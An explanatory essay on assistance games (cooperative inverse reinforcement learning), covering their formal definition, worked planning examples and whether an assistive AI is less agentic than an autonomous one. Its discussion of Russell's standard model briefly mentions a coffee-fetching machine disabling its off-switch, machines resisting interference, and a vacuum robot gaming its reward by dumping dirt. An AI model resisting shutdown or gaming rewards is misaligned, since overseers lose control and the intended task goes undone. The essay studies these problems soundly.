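# Assistance games and whether an assistive AI is less agentic

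## The assistance game in outline

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that work towards the same objective, which only the person knows. The AI system, called the assistant, has to help while working out what would count as help, mostly by watching what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and for some years it was known by that title, or CIRL for short. They begin by requiring that an autonomous system be helpful to people and pose no unwarranted risk.

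Whether an assistive system is less agentic than an autonomous machine is a separate question from whether it is less risky. Here, "agentic" means that a system chooses its actions for their expected effect on some objective. A system could plan hard towards an objective and still be safe, while one that barely plans can still do damage. The question about risk is whether assistance reduces the danger or only changes its source, from a machine that pursues the wrong goal to one that misreads what people want.

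### Terms and definition

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell applies the word to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply acting on someone else's behalf. If a thermostat is an agent, then so is any assistant, and how agentic an assistant is must be a matter of degree.

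A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the total reward it can expect over time. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possibilities before it has any evidence, and the posterior is that set after the agent updates it on the evidence.

With these terms the 2016 definition is short. The game has two players, a human and an assistant, and these parts:

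- a set of states that the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for each player;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible objective parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one, and only the human sees it;
- a reward function R(s, h, a; θ), which turns a state s, a human action h, an assistant action a and the parameter θ into one number, the same for both players;
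- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which fixes how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and θ from the prior. The human learns θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, receive the same reward, and observe each other's action. The world then moves to its next state. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ).

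The assistant's policy takes the history of states and actions as input, but not the reward. The assistant therefore cannot learn what the human wants by trying things and observing the reward, and must instead infer it from what the human does.

Later researchers have changed some details of the game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's preference change from round to round and let the assistant observe the reward its own choice earned. The assistant still does not observe θ, so it cannot tell what another choice would have earned. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the components of the 2016 game but have the human move first in each step, so that the assistant can respond immediately.

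Lazarski and Fisac also give a toy example of an assistant updating its prior. A human and an assistant take turns building one of two shapes, A or B, out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A human who wants A and ignores the assistant will put the next block at the side, while a human who wants B is equally likely to put it at the side or on top. The human puts it at the side, so if the assistant began with probability b on A, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior of 2b/(1 + b). The posterior is two thirds if the prior was one half, but only 40 per cent if the prior was one quarter, in which case the assistant finishes shape B.

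A human who wanted A then cannot get the assistant to build it, since putting a block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B. If the prior on A is below one third, the assistant will build the wrong thing whatever the human does.

This result depends on the assistant's human model, its assumption about how a person with a given objective behaves. Suppose the assistant instead expects people to choose moves that make their goal clear. A human who wanted B would then have put the block on top, because that move leaves no doubt, so a block at the side indicates A, even if A looked unlikely at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in a certain class of games one such move is enough to identify the goal.

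### What the assistant aims at

Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out objectives from behaviour, existed before 2016. A program observes someone act and infers the reward function that would make those actions sensible. One apparent way to use the method is to have a machine infer a person's reward function and then act on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about coffee to argue against having a machine infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. A machine could infer from people's behaviour that they want coffee. If it adopted their reward function, it would want coffee for itself, when it should fetch coffee for them. They instead give the machine one fixed objective, to maximize reward for the human, which it can pursue better as it learns what the human's reward function is.

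It is therefore slightly imprecise to say that the assistant has an uncertain objective. Throughout the game, it aims to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and only its posterior over θ changes. If new evidence suggests that the human wants tea rather than coffee, the assistant fetches tea in pursuit of the same aim. This matters for the question of agency because nothing in the definition makes the assistant pursue that aim less fully. It also has the same discount factor as the human, so it gives the future the same weight.

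The arrangement resembles what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to find incentives that make an employee work for the employer's benefit. Russell says that the assistant, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that in AI the misalignment comes entirely from the information gap, because if people could characterize the correct reward function, they could program it in.

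A large assumption in the assistance game is that engineers can install the aim "maximize this person's reward" exactly as written, and that the only thing left to get wrong is what that reward is. The results about assistance games hold for a machine that already has this aim, and building such a machine is a separate problem.

### From hidden goals to a second player

Treating help as a planning problem with an unknown goal predates the 2016 paper. A group around Alan Fern at Oregon State University had a version in 2007, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* into what they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting over time, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. In the hidden-goal version, the human picks a goal from a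 finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant observes everything except the goal. The two take turns, the assistant may do nothing, and the rewards are the human's. Fern and colleagues call the human "the agent", which is confusing for later readers.

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) describes a standard example, the doorman. A person crosses a grid of cells to fetch something, with a closed door between each cell and the next. The assistant can open doors but does not know where the person is heading. It could ask, but a person and a computer may have no good common language for that. It could instead open the doors towards the most likely destination, or open a door that lies on the way to many destinations.

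In the general version of this model, an assistant can leave the human worse off than having no assistant. The most reassuring guarantee in this work applies to a narrower version, in which the human accepts any suggestion that serves the goal and ignores the rest without penalty. In that version, the assistant can do well by suggesting the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by prior probability. Each time the human declines, at least half of the remaining probability is ruled out. With eight equally likely folders, the expected number of wrong guesses is at most three. In general, it is at most the entropy of the prior over goals, which measures how spread out that prior is.

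The safety guarantee depends on Fern and Tadepalli's assumption that opening a wrong door leaves the person no worse off. This is nearly true for desktop folders, but it becomes much less plausible as the assistant's actions have larger effects, so the guarantee is poor evidence that helpers in general carry little risk.

In all these models, the human is part of the environment. The problem definition includes the human's policy alongside the transition probabilities. This policy may be a poor one, but it is fixed, and it gives the probability of each action for a given state and goal. The assistant predicts the human's actions as it predicts the rest of the environment.

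Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this by making the human a player, so that the human could teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible gives a poor lesson in how to do it. A better teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and mention what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

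*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a sharper example. A person using a coffee machine for the first time can either name today's drink or spend five minutes telling the machine what sort of coffee they like. The longer explanation helps only on later mornings, and only if the machine does not already have the information. What the person should do therefore depends on the machine's posterior, which a policy based only on the state of the world and the person's goal cannot take into account.

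Both players receive the same reward, so both gain when the assistant is better informed, and neither needs a separate incentive to teach or to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games the human does best by accepting a slightly worse result now to give the assistant more information. They also show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP, a problem of acting over time when part of the state is hidden.

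This change demands more of people. Fern's group required a reasonably accurate description of how a person behaves. The 2016 solution also requires the person to carry out their part of a joint plan, the best one the two players could make if they agreed on everything in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program a human to follow such an agreement, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

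### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, one of the four authors of the 2016 paper, put the same idea to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He offers three principles, meant as guidance for the people who build AI systems and not as rules to code into them:

1. A machine should have no objective except to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are.
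3. Its evidence about them should come, in the end, from how people behave.

Each principle has a counterpart in the game. The machine's only objective is the shared reward function, its initial uncertainty is the prior over θ, and the human's actions are the evidence that updates this prior. The match is not exact, because the principles cover human preferences in general and the basic game has only one human. In its progress report, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley describes the assistance game as one formal version of a more general approach (CHAI 2020).

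Russell contrasts the principles with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. In slides from February 2019, Russell (2019) explains the difference by whose objectives count. Machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ours. If people write down the wrong objective, a machine can be intelligent without being beneficial. For example, if a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

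This problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to gather resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any objective. In one of Russell's lecture slides, a machine that must fetch the coffee disables its off-switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A machine that solves an assistance game should, under the right conditions, let people switch it off.

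Russell locates the main difference between the two approaches in the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs. He concedes that uncertainty alone does not produce the difference. If an assistant puts 60 per cent probability on tea and 40 per cent on coffee, and can never learn more, its best policy is to maximize the 60–40 average of the two reward functions, which is a fixed objective like any other. The averaging fails only when further evidence may still arrive, because it can then be better to wait, ask or leave a choice open. If somebody can write the objective down completely, the prior puts all its weight on a single θ and the assistance game reduces to the standard model. The same happens if the prior puts all its weight on the wrong θ, since nothing the human does can then change the posterior.

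## How the assistant plans

At each step of an assistance game, the assistant has to choose an action without knowing the true θ. The optimal assistant plans with its full probability distribution over θ and takes into account that the human's later actions will change that distribution. Planning as if the most likely θ were the true one is generally not optimal.

### One decision

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses a small cooking game as its example. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, the human and the assistant each prepare one unit of one ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. The human cannot name the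 dish, which represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give the equations for a decision in a game of this kind. They let the human see the assistant's action before responding, on the grounds that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. The assistant then goes through these steps:

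1. It starts with a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each possible objective.
2. For each action a that it could take, it predicts how a human with each θ would react. The human model makes good reactions likelier than bad ones: the probability of a reaction h is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the long-run reward that would follow. If β is zero, the human acts at random, and as β grows, the human almost always picks the best reaction.
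3. It computes Q as the reward for the present step plus the discounted reward the pair can expect afterwards, Q = R(s, h, a; θ) + γ·E[Q′]. Here Q′ is the value at the next step, given the belief the assistant will hold by then.
4. It chooses the action with the highest average Q, weighting each combination of θ and h by its probability.
5. It observes what the human does and updates by Bayes' rule, so that the new b(θ) is proportional to the old b(θ) times the probability that a human with that θ would have reacted in this way.

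Because Q′ depends on the updated belief, the value step 3 gives to an informative action includes the benefit of the better decisions it allows later. The assistant therefore needs no separate rule about when to ask a question, since asking is one of the actions it already evaluates. Asking may bring no immediate reward and take some of the human's time, but the answer changes the belief, and step 4 weighs all these effects on the same scale as those of fetching or chopping. The assistant evaluates waiting in the same way.

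In the cooking game, an assistant that gives both dishes equal probability can start with the meat, because both recipes need it. Malik and colleagues give a plan that begins this way. If the human responds with bread or tomatoes, the assistant prepares more of the same ingredient. If the human also prepares meat, the assistant does nothing. The assistant starts useful work before it knows the goal and delays only the choice that depends on the goal.

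### Reducing two players to one

Step 2 is difficult because a human who wants to inform the assistant will choose actions according to what the assistant currently believes. To predict those actions, the assistant has to consider what the human thinks it believes, the human has to consider what the assistant thinks about that, and so on without end. For general problems in which several cooperating players each have private information, the time solution methods take grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

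Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remove this regress by proving that the game reduces to a POMDP. Their proof replaces both players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a table with one action for every possible θ. In the cooking game, the table might assign bread to a human who wants a sandwich and tomatoes to one who wants soup. The human takes the action listed for the actual θ. The coordinator observes this action, updates its probabilities over θ, and issues the next instructions.

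A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies in this way, and the two players can carry out any coordinator's policy, since each can work out what the coordinator would say. The best coordinator therefore earns as much reward as the best pair of policies. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker. Each state in it combines a world state with a value of θ, so a game with 100 world states and six recipes becomes a POMDP with 600 states.

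The reduction works because θ is the only private information, and only the human knows it. The human can therefore in principle compute the assistant's belief from the prior and the history that both have seen.

The assistant's belief is therefore a sufficient statistic. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state of the world and the assistant's posterior over θ. If two different histories leave the kitchen in the same state and the posterior at the same values, the assistant can take the same action after both, so it does not need to keep the full record. This assumes that the human plays the matching policy. If a person's behaviour also depends on habit, or on irritation at something that happened ten minutes ago, the assistant has reason to remember more.

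The reduced problem is still hard, mainly because there are so many possible tables. If the human has |A_H| actions, the assistant has |A_R|, and there are |Θ| possible objectives, the coordinator chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| instructions at every step. With two recipes and four actions each (adding one of three ingredients or doing nothing), there are 4² × 4 = 64 instructions. With six recipes, there are 16,384.

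Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the tables. POMDP planning algorithms work backwards from the end of the game with a Bellman update, which calculates a plan's current value from the values of the situations it can lead to. When the algorithm evaluates a plan for the assistant, that plan already specifies the assistant's future reply to each human action. Because the human knows θ, the algorithm can directly compute the best human action for each θ and ignore every other table. It only has to search the assistant's four actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

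In a test with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved games with six in about a third of a second. The update also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each human action depends on its long-run value, as in step 2 above.

Assistance games remain hard to solve in general. Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast on all of them. Malik and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they were still far from handling the real world, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) is also about scale. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that repeat over many rounds.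 They judge an algorithm by its "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

### Learning and acting in one plan

The coordinator is unnecessary if the human follows a fixed policy, as in the models by Fern's group. The assistant then faces an ordinary POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state and the human's actions are the observations. Hadfield-Menell calls this an assistance-POMDP. Its solution is the assistant's best response, the policy with the highest expected reward given the human's policy.

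A more familiar approach is to learn a reward function first and optimize it afterwards. One program estimates what the person wants and passes a single estimate to a planner, which treats it as certain. This takes much less computation, since planning for one known reward function is not a POMDP. But the planner then has no reason to seek more evidence or leave a choice open. In the cooking game, such a system would have to either watch until it could identify the dish or guess, although preparing the meat was right for both dishes. An assistant that solves the POMDP estimates and plans together, and considers how each action will affect what it later believes.

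In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah describes a robot that enters a place where people have been living and infers their preferences from how they have left it. Their arrangement of the place is good evidence about what the robot should not disturb, which people tend to forget to mention. However, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves, the inferred reward function strongly favours leaving everything as it is. A robot that simply optimizes this function has what Shah calls a status quo bias, and won't be much use for making changes. Shah's solution is to have the robot maximize a reward that only the human knows. The robot uses what it inferred from the place as a prior, which it can update as it interacts with the human.

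The two approaches differ less when all the evidence arrives before the assistant acts, because the assistant then has nothing left to find out. Even so, the human can choose what evidence to give based on how the assistant will use it.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a two-move game. The human makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples. The assistant sees them and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

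The assistant moves last, so it only needs m, the mean of its posterior. It expects 90m from making paperclips, 90(1 − m) from making staples, and 50 from making both, whatever θ is. Its best choice is therefore paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose first that the human acts as though alone, and makes two of whichever item is worth more. If the assistant sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below one half, with a mean of 1/4, so each staple is worth 3/4 on average. It makes 90 more staples, which brings the expected total for all 92 to 69. By symmetry, the expected total is the same if the human makes two paperclips, so it is also 69 before the game starts. An assistant that had not seen the human's choice would have made 50 of each item, for an expected total of 51.5, so watching the human raises the expected total by 17.5.

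However, this goes badly for a human who is almost indifferent between the two. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human acting alone makes two staples. The assistant responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gets 4.1 more from the assistant.

A human who anticipates the assistant's response is in effect choosing among 92 staples, 92 paperclips, and 51 of each. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ), the paperclips 92θ, and the mixed bundle 51, so the mixed bundle is the best choice when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

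| The human makes | θ, if the human acts as though alone | θ, if the human teaches | The assistant makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | below 1/2 | below 41/92 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | exactly 1/2 | 41/92 to 51/92 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | above 1/2 | above 51/92 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The middle range has probability 10/92 and contributes 510/92, or about 5.54, to the expected total. The two outer ranges together contribute 92 × (1 − (51/92)²), or about 63.73. The sum is 6373/92, or about 69.27, a gain of about 0.27 over 69. An assistant that knew θ exactly would raise the total only to about 69.28, so one well-chosen move by the human recovers nearly all of what was lost to the assistant's remaining uncertainty about θ.

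The assistant can interpret a choice of one of each in two ways. If it assumes that people act as though alone, it concludes that θ is exactly one half. If it assumes that people teach, it concludes only that θ is somewhere near one half. The mean of θ is the same under both assumptions, and so is the assistant's response. In this game, the human can therefore teach an assistant that doesn't expect to be taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour in this way, so a model of human behaviour can become wrong because people have understood the machine.

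### Teaching and interpretation in larger games

Teaching helps more in some other games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid, after which the robot continues alone from a random position. An expert heads straight for the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. A teacher also visits other rewarding areas. The researchers compared the two over 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition and measured the robot's regret, which is its shortfall in reward compared with a robot that knows θ. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, teaching cut the average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward function had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten.

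In these games, doing nothing can also be informative. In the optimal solution to the sandwich-and-soup game, a human who wants soup starts by preparing tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting is wasteful for someone working alone, but preparing bread or meat would not show which dish the human wants, because both dishes can use them. The assistant can infer that a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so it makes a sandwich.

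Fisac and colleagues describe a similar game in which the choice is between soup and salad. Waiting is a sign that the human wants soup, because a human who wanted salad would have added spinach. The researchers compare an assistant that interprets the human as a teacher with one that assumes the human acts as though the assistant already knew the goal. The human takes the same actions in both cases, but only the first assistant makes the soup. In a version with four recipes and a fairly rational simulated human (β = 5), the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time when the human taught and the assistant expected it, against 46 per cent under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a much more erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, because the human's actions revealed little about the goal.

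An action sometimes has meaning only by convention. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object seems natural, but pressing it for the red object works equally well if both players expect it. Hadfield-Menell proves that the players can also settle on a convention that is worse than another available one, even though neither could do better by changing policy alone. An assistant that follows its part of an optimal pair of policies may therefore still help poorly if its user follows a different convention.

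Malik and colleagues measured how much success depends on the human's behaviour. In their simulations, the human and robot made the right dish over 90 per cent of the time when the human taught the robot. When the human acted as though alone, this fell to about 70 per cent for a rational human and about 40 per cent for an error-prone one. A pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary, found some signs that people do teach a robot they are working with.

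### When the assistant asks or waits

How much of this planning is about learning depends on how uncertain the assistant is about the human's preferences. If it is certain of them, it plans like any agent with a fixed reward function. It still has to predict the human's actions, because they affect the world, but asking about the human's preferences would only waste time.

An assistant that is uncertain but cannot learn more maximizes its average reward over the possibilities, as with the 60–40 guess between tea and coffee. It is in this position on the last move of the office-supplies game, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should maximize reward for the mean θ. The result can be a compromise that few people would have asked for. With a uniform prior and no demonstration, the assistant makes 50 of each item. If it knew θ, it would make that choice only for values between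 4/9 and 5/9, one ninth of the possible range.

Asking and waiting are worthwhile only when they can reduce the assistant's uncertainty and the answer could change what it does. In the same example, an assistant that has not yet seen the human act should wait if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 17.5. Once it has seen the human make two staples while acting as though alone, learning θ exactly would raise the expected value of its own output from 67.5 to only about 67.8. A question that reduces the human's payoff by more than 0.28 is then not worth asking, even though the assistant still can't tell a θ of 0.05 from one of 0.45.

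Asking is more valuable when a wrong guess cannot be undone. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, assume that the program can recover from any error. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) drop this assumption and study algorithms that avoid irreparable errors by asking for help. They prove that in their setting, any algorithm that avoids such errors also earns high reward, in the sense that its average shortfall per step goes to zero over time.

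## What makes a system agentic, and whether the assistant is less so

An optimal assistant predicts how the human will react to each action it could take, compares the long-run results, and asks a question when the answer is worth the delay. Whether this makes it more or less agentic than an autonomous machine depends on the definition of "agentic". The word covers several properties, including how hard a system pursues an objective and how much it does without supervision, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, it may pursue an objective hard even though a person approves every step.

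### Definitions of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judges agency by what he calls the intentional stance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this as the view that a system is an agent if an observer can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimize an objective. The system doesn't need any particular internal process to qualify.

However, outward behaviour can mislead. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that, by accident, is the perfect size to block a pipe and so is optimal for reducing the flow of water. They therefore propose a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would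 set other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it starts heading left, it had been going right because the cheese was usually there.

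The test only works if the change comes before the system settles on its policy. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat goes on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the trained policy is frozen and fails the test, while the training process passes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever process created them.

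Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal that people give it without their spelling out how;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening;
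- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over a long horizon.

They compare two ways to compile a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, and the user may no longer be able to choose which papers matter.

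*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer scale, rating systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G). Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with a small effect scores E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it can only reach the world through people, and E.3 if it acts on physical things directly. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly (GC.1) to goals that the system breaks into many competing subgoals (GC.4) and beyond.

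These ratings describe a system in its setting, so a model's profile can change when it gains a new tool. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1. A Waymo self-driving car scores A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, uses a much stricter definition. She calls something an agent only if it acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on itself. She holds that no current machine does this, and that AI is a tool which should stay under human control. By her standard, none of an assistant, a self-driving car or AlphaGo is an agent, so her definition doesn't support the claim that an assistant is less agentic than other machines.

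### Autonomy, capability and a goal of one's own

Autonomy is the property that people most often confuse with agency. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design a system to act without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and decides, and the system helps on demand.
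2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over the system's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the system takes the lead and asks the user for preferences and feedback.
4. Approver: the system turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues instead define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has more autonomy and less agency than a program with many tools that stops to ask for feedback. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction. They call factory robots that work for long periods without an operator autonomous, but not agents, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

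An older sense of "autonomy" has almost the opposite implication. In their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review that draws on 21 works about agentic AI, still cites this sense. By this definition, an assistant that has to learn θ is more autonomous than a machine whose designers specified its objective.

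Capability is also a separate property. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can make a very capable system consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one work on its own on a simple, well-defined task. AlphaGo was among the best Go players in the world, but it scores low on efficacy and generality because it could affect nothing except a game of Go.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven influential definitions of an AI agent, and only one, by Franklin and Graesser in 1997, includes the system's own agenda. In another, by Wooldridge in 1999, agents act to meet their design objectives. The rest involve tasks, goals or simply perceiving and acting.

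### Four systems compared

The table applies the definitions to four systems. The assistant's ratings on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales are for the simulated cooking game with sandwiches and soup.

| Definition | Thermostat | Code completer | Question-answering system | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Hardly, since its rule is as simple as its goal | Partly | Partly | Yes |
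| Kenton and colleagues | Not alone, but yes with its design process | Not once frozen, but yes with its training | Not once frozen, but yes with its training | Yes if it replans, otherwise only with its planner |
| Chan and colleagues | Direct impact, but no planning and a fully specified method | Little directness, little planning | More underspecified, little directness | High on all four |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 | A.1, E.2, GC.1, G.2 | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 | A.3, E.1, G.1, with goal complexity open to argument |
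| Feng and colleagues | Close to level 5 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Any level |

The thermostat's classification comes from Kenton and colleagues, the level 1 rating for code completion comes from Feng and colleagues, and the question-answering scores are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5. The other entries apply the definitions to typical systems, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

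The scales rate a thermostat very differently. It ranks near the top of Feng's levels because it runs unattended once somebody has set it, but near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, which also counts how many tasks a system can automate. Because the thermostat acts on a physical room, it gets the same efficacy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer tools. That score looks wrong, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their values as rough heuristics that need refinement.

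Code completers and question-answering systems are rated low mainly because a person decides whether to accept the code or believe the answer. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) similarly notes that chatbots often cause harm through users who act on their output, for instance by running malicious code, whereas agentic systems can break into a website themselves.

The optimal assistant scores high on all of Chan and colleagues' characteristics. Its actions directly affect the transition probabilities, with no approval step. It maximizes an explicit quantity over a horizon that the discount factor sets. It is also more underspecified than an ordinary agent, because its designers leave out most of the goal as well as how to reach it.

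The intentional stance also gives a clear answer if the observer picks the right objective. Someone who watches the cooking assistant prepare meat and concludes it wants to make a sandwich will be surprised when the human adds tomatoes and the assistant does too. An observer who instead assumes it is trying to make whatever the human wants, without yet knowing what that is, will predict both moves.

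Kenton's test needs more care, because the assistant constantly changes its *behaviour* without changing its *policy*, which already specifies what to do after tomatoes and after bread. The test is whether the assistant would change its policy if, say, its action for adding meat started to add tomatoes instead. An assistant that recomputes its plan from an updated model of the kitchen will choose another action and pass the test. One that looks up its moves in a stored table will keep the same policy, and only the planning program that produced the table counts as an agent.

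Goal complexity is the hardest rating to assign. Making soup or a sandwich is a simple goal, perhaps GC.2. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include the ability to interpret underspecified objectives under GC.5, their highest level, and that is the assistant's purpose. They also link goal complexity to the computation required. Uncertainty about the dish makes planning harder, so if anything it raises the assistant's score.

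### The case for a less agentic helper

Despite these ratings, there is an intuitive argument for regarding a helper as less agentic. Set out in full, it goes:

1. A system is more agentic the more it pursues a goal of its own, acts without waiting for people, and has a drive to gain or keep control.
2. A helper's goal belongs to the human.
3. A helper asks and waits when it is unsure.
4. A helper has no drive to dominate.
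5. Therefore, a helper is less agentic than an autonomous machine.

Most of the weight falls on premise 1, which mixes several things that the definitions keep apart.

A machine that takes its goal from a human can plan exactly as it would if the goal were its own. Suppose two machines in the cooking game both know that soup is the dish to make. One is rewarded for soup, the other for the human getting what they want, which is soup. They face the same calculation and make the same moves, because the planning equations don't include where the reward function came from. Serving someone else's goal is even part of the idea of agency that Chan and colleagues start from. They say algorithmic systems have agency in the sense used in principal–agent theory, where the agent acts on a principal's behalf. An assistance game removes the conflict of interest between the two parties but keeps the delegation.

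If the human turns out to want a sandwich instead of soup, a machine with a fixed goal of making soup keeps making it, while a machine that takes its goal from the human changes course. This is a good reason to prefer the second machine, but it gives the human more influence only over what the machine works toward, and the machine puts in no less effort.

Asking and waiting reduce how much the assistant does on its own, but Feng and colleagues treat seeking approval as a matter of autonomy, not agency. The system's reason for asking also matters. They have in mind a developer who *requires* a capable system to consult its user, whereas the optimal assistant in an assistance game is under no such requirement. It asks when it expects asking to serve the objective, and choosing actions on that basis is what being agentic means here.

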